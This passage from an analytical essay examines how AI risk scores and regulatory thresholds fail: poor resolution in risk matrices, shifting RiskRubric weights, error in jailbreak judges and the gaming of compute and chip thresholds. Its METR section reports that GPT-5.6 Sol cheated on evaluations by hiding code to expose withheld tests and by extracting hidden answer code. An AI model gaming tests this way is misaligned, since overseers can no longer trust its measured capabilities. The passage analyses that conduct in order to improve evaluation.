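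One limit of risk matrices is poor resolution. Suppose a cell covers likelihoods from 1 to 10 percent and severities from 10 to 100 deaths. Expected deaths then range from 0.1 to 10, so two risks with the same colour can differ by a factor of 100. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, a simple grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above.

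| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Y is the larger risk but gets the lower rating. For both hazards, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Cox showed that when this is true of all the hazards, every "low" hazard is a larger risk than every "medium" one. Using the colours to pick the larger risk from a low and a medium hazard would then always give the wrong answer, which is worse than choosing at random.

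This happens when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse outcomes tend to be less likely. AI systems may well follow this pattern, because developers tend to put their strictest protections on their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A matrix may therefore be least reliable for comparing a powerful, well-guarded model with a weaker one that anyone can download.

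Cox also found that different people can reasonably give the same risk opposite ratings, because severity is uncertain and they have to decide which outcome to rate. If a model's most likely misuse is minor fraud and its worst is a pandemic, one assessor might rate the fraud and another the pandemic.

### A grade that depends on the weights

In June 2026, CSA announced new weights for RiskRubric, partly because customers increasingly use AI agents that act on their own. Catteddu (2026) explains in *RiskRubric Updates* that "excessive agency", which tests whether a system stays within its limits, replaces reputation. The reputation pillar had mixed up the developer's track record with the model's behaviour.

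| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 90 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 90 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 90 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 90 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 90 |
| Excessive agency | 0% | 16% | 40 |

If the total is a simple weighted average, the example system had a score of 90 under the old weights. Under the new ones it gets:

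0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 40 = 82

The system has not changed. The new score is probably more informative, because an agent that ignores its limits is a hazard and the old score didn't measure that. But the announcement gives no evidence that 16 percent is the right weight. At 10 percent the system would score 85, and at 30 percent it would score 75.

Whether the grade also drops depends on the cut-offs, which neither the launch post nor the 2026 announcement gives. At launch, the median model scored 81 and 54 percent of models had an A or a B, so a B must have started at 81 or lower. Under the launch cut-offs, 82 is therefore at least a B, but whether 90 was an A is less clear. SecurityScorecard (2025), which grades organisations' computer security, starts its A at 90. With that cut-off, the system would fall from an A to a B, and a hospital that required an A would have to reject a system it had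 accepted the day before.

The launch post suggests that buyers could set a minimum score, such as 75. Under the new weights, a system that scored 0 for excessive agency and 90 on every other pillar would still pass, since 0.84 × 90 is 75.6. A minimum for each pillar would prevent this. John Carberry, a marketing executive at the security company Xcape, suggests this kind of minimum in an article by ReversingLabs, a software security company. He says a buyer could reject any model below a B for security or privacy.

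The Cloud Security Alliance's more detailed method, *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), calculates scores from the impact, likelihood and success rate of attacks. Success rates are easier to check than a general impression of a model, but the method's designers still have to decide how much each attack matters.

### Errors near a threshold

Even a well-chosen score contains measurement error, which matters most near a threshold. Suppose a system counts as high-risk if it scores 50 or more, and one model's true score is 52. If the test has a standard error of 3 points and errors are normally distributed, the model would score below 50 on about 25 percent of tests.

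A standard error of 3 points is realistic. A test with about 280 independent yes-or-no questions has an error of that size when a model gets around half of them right. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the error, and the model would then fall on the wrong side of the threshold about 9 percent of the time. More questions wouldn't reduce errors that all go in the same direction, such as those of an automated judge that keeps missing the same kind of harmful answer.

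MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses such a judge to measure how well models withstand jailbreaks. Its benchmark, AILuminate Jailbreak, tests a model on potentially harmful prompts, first without jailbreak techniques and then with them. A language model classifies each answer as a violation or not. MLCommons reports that in draft version 0.5 this evaluator had a "false safe" rate of 17.1 percent and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7 percent. It says these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

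The percentage of violations determines the grade. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers models that take text and produce text, shows these lines:

| Grade | Share of answers that violate the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | 0.1–7.7% |
| Good | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | Above 46.3% |

The upper three thresholds are about 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times 15.4 percent. This matches the method of MLCommons' original safety benchmark, which compares each system with a reference system, so the reference here probably broke the rules in about 15.4 percent of its answers. Only the threshold for "Excellent" is absolute. A model that gave harmful answers to one in five prompts would be rated "Good", meaning roughly as safe as the reference. If the next version used a safer reference, the same model could drop to "Fair" or "Poor".

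Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 of the 39 systems. They fairly clearly weaken these systems, but the grade of any one system is less certain. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of every system's harmless answers, even a system that never broke the rules would appear to break them about 30 percent of the time and get a "Fair". Yet the same evaluator rated three systems "Very Good" before the jailbreaks, with apparent violation rates below 7.7 percent.

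The error rates must therefore vary greatly with the kind of answer, or MLCommons calculated them on a different basis. Either way, a reader can't simply use them to correct a grade. The style of the answers is one reason a judge's errors may vary. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's answers could change a safety judge's rate of missed violations by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

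### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the largest uncertainty comes from the rule for what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

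GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
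| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a regulator had set a trigger at 50 hours, the model would have been below it under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above it under the other two rules. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

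Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as instructed, which is what most customers want to know. But for an assessor worried about loss of control, finding a hidden answer shows both an ability to get around restrictions and a willingness to do so. Under METR's usual rule, cheating lowers the score of a model that would otherwise have succeeded. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though this approach seems neutral.

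METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably sensible, but it came from expert judgement after the score had failed. OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

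### Agreement between scorers

The best evidence about how such scores perform comes from CVSS, which security teams have used since 2005. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users. The participants rated some of the inputs inconsistently, even for very common types of vulnerability. When 59 participants rated the same vulnerabilities again in a follow-up survey, 68 percent gave different severity ratings. Most participants knew about the system's problems but still found it useful.

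These people already used a well-documented scale. The jailbreak scales are new and require harder judgements, such as how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. A developer and a researcher could therefore honestly disagree about a level. The Frontier Model Forum could measure this disagreement by having several teams independently score the same 20 jailbreaks before it finalises its framework.

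More concrete questions should improve agreement among assessors. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) object that companies usually ask staff to estimate likelihood and impact directly, so optimism and pressure to release a product can influence the estimates. They propose using 64 observable factors instead. To judge the likelihood of a biased decision, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone had tested the system for bias and how often similar incidents had occurred.

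Two assessors can check such facts against the same documents. Murphy and Matthews add up the factors and argue that small overlaps between them hardly affect the total. But the assessors could agree on all 64 answers and still get a poor measure of risk if the total gave too little weight to the most important factors.

RiskRubric's new version has a similar limitation. Several companies will run their own tests, and each must get reasonably stable results when it repeats them. A confidence index will show how many of them contributed to a score. However, three companies whose tests all miss the same kind of attack would produce a higher confidence index than one company whose tests catch it.

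### Whether higher scores predict more harm

Security researchers can compare CVSS scores with what attackers do. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) used a design that medical researchers had used to link smoking with lung cancer. They compared the scores of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with the scores of similar vulnerabilities. They found that fixing a vulnerability just because it had a high score was no better than choosing at random. A published demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability was a significantly better warning sign, and an exploit for sale on the black market was better still.

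FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, published a comparison that is somewhat more favourable to CVSS. It covered 139,473 vulnerabilities in October 2023, of which attackers exploited 3,852 over the following 30 days. FIRST compared a CVSS threshold of 7 out of 10 with a threshold of 10 percent on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance of exploitation from data that include past attacks. The last row below shows the expected result of randomly choosing the same number of vulnerabilities as the CVSS threshold selects.

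| Rule | Vulnerabilities selected | Exploited ones caught | Share of all exploited | Share of selection exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |
| Random choice | 80,024 | about 2,210 | 57% | 3% |

A security team that fixed every vulnerability meeting the CVSS threshold would have fixed more of the exploited ones than if it had picked the same number at random, but it would have had to fix more than half of all vulnerabilities. With EPSS, the team would have fixed about three quarters as many exploited vulnerabilities with less than a twentieth of the work.

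The CVSS base score describes how severe a vulnerability is, and FIRST warns users not to treat it as a measure of risk. Companies may fix high-scoring vulnerabilities sooner, leaving attackers fewer chances to exploit them. But many organisations use the score to decide what to fix first, and developers could easily make the same mistake with jailbreak levels.

No AI risk score appears to have passed a comparable test against later harm, partly for lack of data. Security researchers have thousands of exploited vulnerabilities to study each month, but nobody has a large sample of AI-enabled disasters. Models also change so quickly that a score may be obsolete before enough harm has occurred to test it.

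An accurate score can also look wrong if developers act on it. If a high score leads a developer to add safeguards that prevent an attack, the records will show a high-risk model that caused no harm. Researchers would need to compare models with similar scores but different safeguards, or account for the safeguards in some other way.

Smaller harms would be easier to study. The Canadian government publishes impact levels for its automated decision systems, so researchers could check whether officials overturn more decisions from systems at higher levels, or whether those systems' decisions do more damage. CSA could compare RiskRubric grades with later security incidents at companies that use the models. MLCommons anonymised its jailbreak results, so outsiders can't do the same with its grades. Neither study would show whether a score can predict a pandemic, but a score that failed to predict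 ordinary harms would be hard to trust for rare ones.

### The case for a rough filter

Requiring proof that a score is predictive before anyone uses it would be too strict, because people have to make decisions in the meantime. Arnault Chazareix, an engineering manager at the security company GitGuardian, defends RiskRubric on these grounds in the ReversingLabs article. He says it is "probably" better than what most people currently do, "which is nothing".

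Psychologists have some evidence for this view. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed cases in which researchers predicted outcomes, such as students' grades, by adding up a few relevant measurements. Even with equal or random weights, these sums often predicted outcomes better than experts did. Experts are good at choosing which factors matter but worse at combining them consistently. The exact weights in a score like RiskRubric's may therefore matter less than the choice of inputs.

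However, Dawes's cases had advantages that AI risk scores lack. Researchers knew which measurements were linked to good outcomes and could check their predictions against what happened. Simple sums also work best when the effect of each factor doesn't depend on the others. Capability and access do depend on each other in this way, because a dangerous ability does much more harm when many people can use it.

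How accurate a score needs to be depends on how it is used. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a simple score selects 30 models that include 4 of the 5. Choosing 30 at random would find only 1 or 2 on average, so the score would help regulators decide which models to test first, even if it used inputs only indirectly related to harm, such as training compute. They would still need another way to find the fifth. If regulators instead used the score to decide which models needed strong safeguards, with no further testing, 26 harmless models would be restricted unnecessarily and the fifth dangerous model would go on sale without those safeguards.

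## Why a fixed threshold rewards changing the measurement

A score that identifies 4 of the 5 dangerous models does so only while developers don't try to change their scores. Once developers know the threshold and the consequences of exceeding it, some will change their plans to stay below it. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows which developers have a reason to do this, and how.

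### A developer near the threshold

Suppose a regulator scores systems from 0 to 100, and obligations such as testing, security and reporting begin at a threshold T. Meeting them costs a developer F. The developer plans a system that would score x, somewhere above T, and can lower the score at a cost of c per point. Getting below the threshold is worth the money when:

c × (x − T) < F

Suppose the threshold T is 50 and the obligations above it cost a developer F = $6 million. If the only way to lower the score is to make the system less hazardous, at $1 million per point, developers planning scores between 50 and 56 will do so. A developer planning a score of 54 will spend $4 million to save $6 million. A developer planning a score of 60 would have to spend $10 million, so it will accept the obligations. Both outcomes are good for safety.

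Suppose developers can also change the measurement alone, for instance by coaching a model on the kind of question the test contains, for $0.2 million per point. Every developer planning a score between 50 and 80 can now afford to get below the threshold without making its system any less hazardous. The developer planning 54 also switches from a real reduction to coaching, because coaching costs $0.8 million and the reduction costs $4 million. Cheap gaming therefore lets much more dangerous systems escape the threshold, and it also replaces real reductions in hazard.

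The range of planned scores that move is F divided by c, so heavier obligations widen it:

| Way of lowering the score | Cost per point | Scores that move if F is 6 | Scores that move if F is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction in the hazard | 1 | 50–56 | 50–62 |
| Change to the measurement only | 0.2 | 50–80 | 50–100 |

With F at 12, changing the measurement can bring every system on the scale below the threshold. This is awkward for regulators, who want the most dangerous systems to carry the heaviest obligations.

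The threshold also gives developers far from it no incentive to modestly lower their scores. A developer at 95 pays the same F as one at 85, and a developer at 40 gains nothing by reaching 30.

### Notches in car ratings and French payrolls

A notch is a point where a small change in a measured input causes a jump in cost or obligation. Most income taxes avoid notches at their bracket limits because someone who earns a dollar over the limit pays the higher rate only on that dollar. In the model, a developer whose score rises from 49 to 50 takes on the whole $6 million.

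Notches produce a visible excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold, called bunching. If developers planned one system at each whole number from 50 to 79, and all could change the measurement at 0.2 per point, the regulator would see 30 systems at 49 and none between 49 and 80. Without the gaming, those systems would have averaged 64.5, so a score of 49 would understate their hazard by about 15 points on average. Researchers detect bunching by estimating how cases would be distributed without the threshold, then counting how many extra cases fall just beside it.

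Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, looked for this in American fuel-economy policy. The Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars rises in steps. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 for one rated just below that, so a manufacturer that sells 10,000 of the lower-rated cars can save $10 million by raising the rating a tenth of a mile per gallon. The fuel-economy labels on new cars also have steps, because they show rounded figures. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers responded to both policies by precisely manipulating their ratings so that cars just qualified for the better treatment.

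A tenth of a mile per gallon saves a driver almost no fuel. Even a manufacturer that earned it honestly, say by fitting a slightly lighter part, would get a reward far out of proportion to the benefit. The study therefore supports the part of the model in which the companies that move are those close to a notch and able to adjust the measured input finely.

The French evidence covers many more companies. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The number of firms peaks at 49 employees, then drops and stays lower for larger sizes. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how costly the laws must be to produce this pattern. The estimate was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, which for a firm with 50 employees is roughly the cost of one more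 employee.

The cost varies by industry. A summary from the Banque de France puts it at about 2.3 percent of labour costs in manufacturing, 3.5 percent in transport and 0.8 percent in business services, probably because each industry has its own rules. A single legal threshold can therefore create notches of very different sizes. The same would be true for AI developers if a security requirement meant a few new locks for some and a new data centre for others.

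The bunching at the French threshold is clear, but its cost is less certain because estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the labour market. In an earlier version of the study, which used data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the economy at less than 1 percent of GDP if wages can adjust freely, but more than 5 percent if they can't fall. In both cases, workers lost most and small firms gained.

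Bunching shows that companies respond to a threshold, but not how. A French firm with 49 employees may have stopped hiring, or it may have hired contractors or moved some of its staff to a second company. If it stopped hiring, it changed what it does, not just its employee count. Similarly, AI models clustered just below 10²⁵ FLOP could be models that their developers kept small, or models as capable as larger ones that their developers built in another way.

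Such a cluster would also be hard to find. Garicano and colleagues had thirteen years of data on all French firms, but there are far fewer large AI models. Noisy measurements blur the pattern further. Compute is easy to plan, so a developer can aim just below a compute threshold. But if a test has a standard error of 3 points, a developer that wants to be 95 percent sure of scoring below 50 has to aim for about 45. More cautious developers will aim lower, so scores will spread out below the threshold, and developers could be gaming it even if there is no sharp peak.

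### How a short list of inputs lowers the cost

The cost per point, c, depends on how the score combines its inputs. Under a compensatory rule, such as a sum or an average, a developer can adjust whichever input is cheapest to change.

Suppose the score is the average of three ratings from 0 to 100, where higher means more dangerous: 80 for capability, 50 for access and 50 for gaps in documentation. The average is 60. To get it down to 48, the developer has to take 36 points off the ratings in total. At $1 million a point for capability, $0.5 million for access and $0.1 million for documentation, the options cost:

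- 36 for making the model less capable
- 18 for restricting access to it
- 3.6 for filling in the missing documents

With F still at 6, only the paperwork is worth doing. It brings the system below the threshold but leaves it as capable and as widely available as before. The documents may have some value, but concern about missing documents was not the reason for setting the threshold at 50.

Developers can more easily get under a fixed threshold by changing a measurement when the score has few inputs. With three equally weighted inputs, taking 36 points off one lowers the average by 12. With ten, it lowers the average by only 3.6, so the developer would have to change several inputs for the same reduction. But a longer list isn't always safer, because any added input might be easier to manipulate than the existing ones.

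Rewarding a score also gives people a reason to put less effort into what it leaves out. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this effect to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers would respond strongly to incentive pay. Most jobs consist of several tasks, some of which are hard to measure, and a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, if a school pays teachers by test results, they have a reason to spend less time on anything the test doesn't cover.

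An AI developer has to divide its effort in the same way. Suppose a company has ten safety staff, five who train its model to refuse dangerous requests and five who watch for misuse after release. The score counts refusals on a test but not monitoring, and each extra person working on refusals lowers it by 2 points. If the system would score 57, moving four people from monitoring to refusals lowers the score to 49. This costs almost nothing because the company was already paying all ten. The company hasn't cheated, and the model does refuse more often. But only one person is left to notice the attackers who get through, so the overall risk may have gone up.

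Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore argue that weak incentives can be better than strong ones when important work goes unmeasured. In the threshold model, a weaker incentive corresponds to a smaller F, which graduated obligations could provide.

### When effort counts as gaming

Computer scientists study similar problems as "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which designs a rule for sorting cases, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and can change the case at a cost before the Jury sorts it. The Jury aims to sort each case by what it was before any change. For a broad class of cost functions, the paper gives efficient methods for designing rules whose error is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

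A regulator can anticipate the Contestant by setting the threshold below the true score it wants to catch. Using the earlier numbers, if every developer can change the measurement at a cost of 0.2 per point to avoid a cost of 6, each can move its score by up to 30 points. A regulator that wants to catch systems with a true score of 50 or more could therefore put the threshold at 20. Getting below it would cost a developer at 49 about 5.8, while a developer at 51 would need 6.2 and would accept the obligations instead, so the rule would again separate the two groups correctly.

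But lowering the threshold to 20 would also burden developers of fairly harmless systems. Every developer with a true score between 20 and 50 would have to either pay for gaming that made nobody safer or report honestly and take on obligations meant for systems at 50. The regulator would also need to know what gaming costs. If one developer could lower its score for 0.1 per point, its system could have a true score of 79 and still be measured below 20.

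In the game of Hardt and colleagues, every change by the Contestant counts as a distortion. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that the evaluator wants some of the effort people put into improving their scores. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who divides test preparation into seven kinds: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want to see only the first three. Much of what a developer might do to a risk score would fall between hard work and cheating, as when the company with ten safety staff reallocated four of them.

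Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when an evaluator can get people to put in the kind of effort it wants. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, which improves both grades, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each grade, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test grade only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework grade only. A student who wants to raise just one grade then gains more per hour by cheating or copying than by studying.

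If the two count equally and each hour adds as many points as the last, an hour of studying still adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds only 1.5, so the student studies. But if the test counts for 80 percent of the grade, cheating on it adds 2.4 points an hour, so the student cheats. Studying is the best choice when the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

Good weights can't always solve the problem. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, a student could match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the grades further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no rule that rewards better grades can get the student to study. They also prove that whenever any such rule works, a simple weighted sum can too. So a more elaborate formula won't fix a risk score if developers can produce the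 same inputs with less effort by gaming.

Their result suggests choosing inputs that would all improve if the hazard really fell. Keeping dangerous biology out of a model's training data should lower its scores on written questions, laboratory planning and long research tasks, whereas a developer that trains the model to fail has to do so separately for each. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar point about restaurants on a review site, where an owner can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but serving better food increases both good reviews and check-ins.

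A threshold gives a weaker incentive than this theory predicts, because the theory assumes that students always gain from a higher grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies people who want to pass with reasonably high probability and who may not fully understand the rule. Their situation is closer to that of a developer facing a trigger, who has no reason to keep reducing the hazard once the score is safely below 50.

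Sometimes the easiest way to get a better score hurts the people the score is supposed to protect. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who studied a tool for predicting child neglect. The tool counted a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing, so families had a reason to go without help to avoid being labelled high-risk. Similarly, Canada's questionnaire gives unknown answers the lowest score, which could discourage departments from investigating.

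### What Goodhart's law covers

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, only one of which requires anyone to have different aims from the regulator.

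In the most basic form of Goodhart's law, called regressional, anyone who picks the systems with the best scores also picks those whose measurement errors were most favourable. Suppose models' true risk scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's errors have a standard deviation of 5, and both follow a normal distribution. A model that scores 20 points below average then has a true score only 16 points below average, on average. The safest-looking models are therefore a little less safe than they look, even if every developer is honest, and this happens with any inexact measure.

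Extremal failures happen when people rely on a relationship outside the range in which they observed it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer match the damage. Researchers learned how compute relates to ability from models trained in ordinary ways. That relationship may be a poor guide to the ability of a model designed to be as capable as possible on just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

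In causal failures, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. If someone uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills, building enough of them changes the wind. A teacher who alters the grades in the register changes the measure directly, so the grades no longer reflect what the pupils learned.

The threshold model is an adversarial case of Goodhart's law, in which other people have aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a bounty on dead cobras that the British supposedly offered in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more of them. The regulator creates this sort of problem when it rewards a measure that people can change in ways it didn't anticipate.

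Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A longer test reduces the effect of luck on the scores but doesn't stop developers from coaching their models, and punishing developers who cheat won't help if the score has stopped tracking risk.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version holds depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. Long-tailed gaps, where extreme cases aren't that rare, favour the strong version. A test would have such a gap if it were usually off by a few points but occasionally missed a catastrophic ability completely.

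### Choosing which test to report

Developers can also lower a score without touching the model or coaching it, simply by testing it several times. Take the earlier model with a true score of 52, which falls below the threshold of 50 on about 25 percent of tests. If the developer runs three independent tests and reports the lowest, the chance that at least one falls below is:

1 − 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.58

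So the model gets into the lower band 58 percent of the time, and with ten tests it would do so 94 percent of the time. The cost is that of rerunning the test, which may be trivial compared with F if the test is automated.

If the developer reported the average of the same three results, the score would be more accurate. The standard error would fall from 3 points to about 1.7, and the model would be put in the wrong band only about 12 percent of the time. Extra testing can therefore improve a score or corrupt it, depending on who chooses what to report, and an outsider who sees only one number can't tell which happened.

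The 58 percent figure depends on the tests' errors being independent. Three runs of the same test share any flaws in its questions or its judge, so their results tend to agree, and the developer gains less by choosing among them. If they always agreed, the chance would stay at 25 percent. Developers can get more variety by changing the prompts, the number of attempts or the tools the model may use. Each choice might be defensible alone, so a team could end up with the most favorable version of the test without anyone intending to deceive the regulator.

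### When the saving isn't worth it

Sometimes a rule is meant to get people below a threshold. If a law limits how much explosive a warehouse may hold and the owner stores 49 tonnes instead of 60, an explosion would do less damage, even if the owner cut the amount to avoid an inspection. This works because the measured input causes the hazard. Training compute is a mixed case, because a developer can avoid the obligations by using less of it and still keep most of the model's ability by using better data or a parent model's outputs.

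Developers also care about more than F. Customers may avoid a company they catch gaming its scores, and courts may make it pay for harm its system causes. A company that considered only the cost of the obligations would not have taken Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4.

Penalties fit into the model easily. If an audit catches gaming with probability p and the penalty is P, gaming is worthwhile only when:

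c × (x − T) + p × P < F

A 10 percent chance of a $30 million penalty is an expected penalty of $3 million. It is then worth spending at most $3 million on changing the measurement, which halves the range where gaming is profitable, from 50–80 to 50–65. At the same odds, a $60 million penalty would make gaming unprofitable for everyone. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the lever as "audit risk".

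But p depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor with access to a developer's records could find the two test results the developer left out. An auditor who only repeats the published test on a coached model will get the same low score the developer did, so p stays close to zero no matter how often the auditor returns.

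## How measured inputs have been moved in practice

The strongest evidence of gaming is documented intent, where a company or an official has said that the company designed a product to fit a rule. A pattern of behaviour is weaker evidence, because it may have an innocent explanation. In some cases, someone has only shown how a developer could get below a threshold, without catching anyone doing it.

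### Chips designed around an export rule

The best-documented case concerns the chips that developers use to train AI models. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips to China, so its rules have to define "powerful" in numbers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it a year later. The two versions use three measurements between them:

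- Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gets 312 × 16 = 4,992.
- Interconnect speed is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.
- Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

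The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a slower interconnect. It later offered them the H800, a version of the more powerful H100 that also had a slower interconnect.

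| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect speed (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

Export Compliance Daily describes the A800 and H800 as products that Nvidia developed to comply with the controls, so the intent is documented. Selling them was legal. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could leave processing performance unchanged and change only the interconnect. The H800's processing performance was more than three times the threshold, but the chip was still outside the rule.

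The slower interconnect made it harder to train large models but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 was competitive with leading American models at the time.

In October 2023, BIS dropped interconnect speed from the rule. The restrictions now covered any chip that exceeded either the old processing performance threshold of 4,800 or a new density threshold "designed to preempt future workarounds". The density threshold was 5.92 and applied to chips with a processing performance of at least 1,600. Without it, a manufacturer could divide a large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and let the customer reconnect them.

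The A800 and H800 both exceeded 4,800 for processing performance, so dropping the interconnect condition would have been enough to capture them. Officials said the density threshold would capture both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily, but that threshold was more useful against chips that nobody had built yet.

BIS also required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the restricted range. The requirement covered chips with a processing performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. That put it 1.3 percent below the 2,400 performance threshold and about 9 percent below the 3.2 density threshold.

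Nvidia had cut interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second while the rule measured it, then restored it to 900 on the H20, the same as the H100's, once the rule no longer did. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which neither rule measured. Memory speed matters a lot when a model answers users, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters. A chip with 15 percent of the H100's processing performance could therefore still be attractive for running models.

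In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. In July, the government said it would grant the licences. It had thus added interconnect speed to the rule, removed it and partly restored it in less than three years.

The revised rule achieved more than the original. To sell the H20, Nvidia had to give up 85 percent of the H100's processing performance, which makes the chip much less useful for training. With the A800, it gave up only a third of the A100's interconnect speed. A threshold that is gamed can still reduce what the regulator cares about if the measured input is close to it.

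This case involves a chip seller and an export rule, not a risk score for a model. Chip specifications are also easier to check than a model's abilities, since customers can measure them and would complain if they were wrong. But the case still shows how precisely a company can design around published thresholds and compensate with features the rule doesn't cover. Buyers can also get around the controls by buying chips resold through other countries or by combining many weaker chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume officials can detect both practices but do nothing to give them that ability.

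### How a developer could lower its compute count

The evidence on training compute is much weaker. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four techniques that could keep a capable model below a legal threshold, but they don't accuse any developer of using them to avoid a rule.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
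|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: train an existing model further | None, but the extra training may go uncounted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation: let a new model learn from an existing one | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if its "teacher" is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
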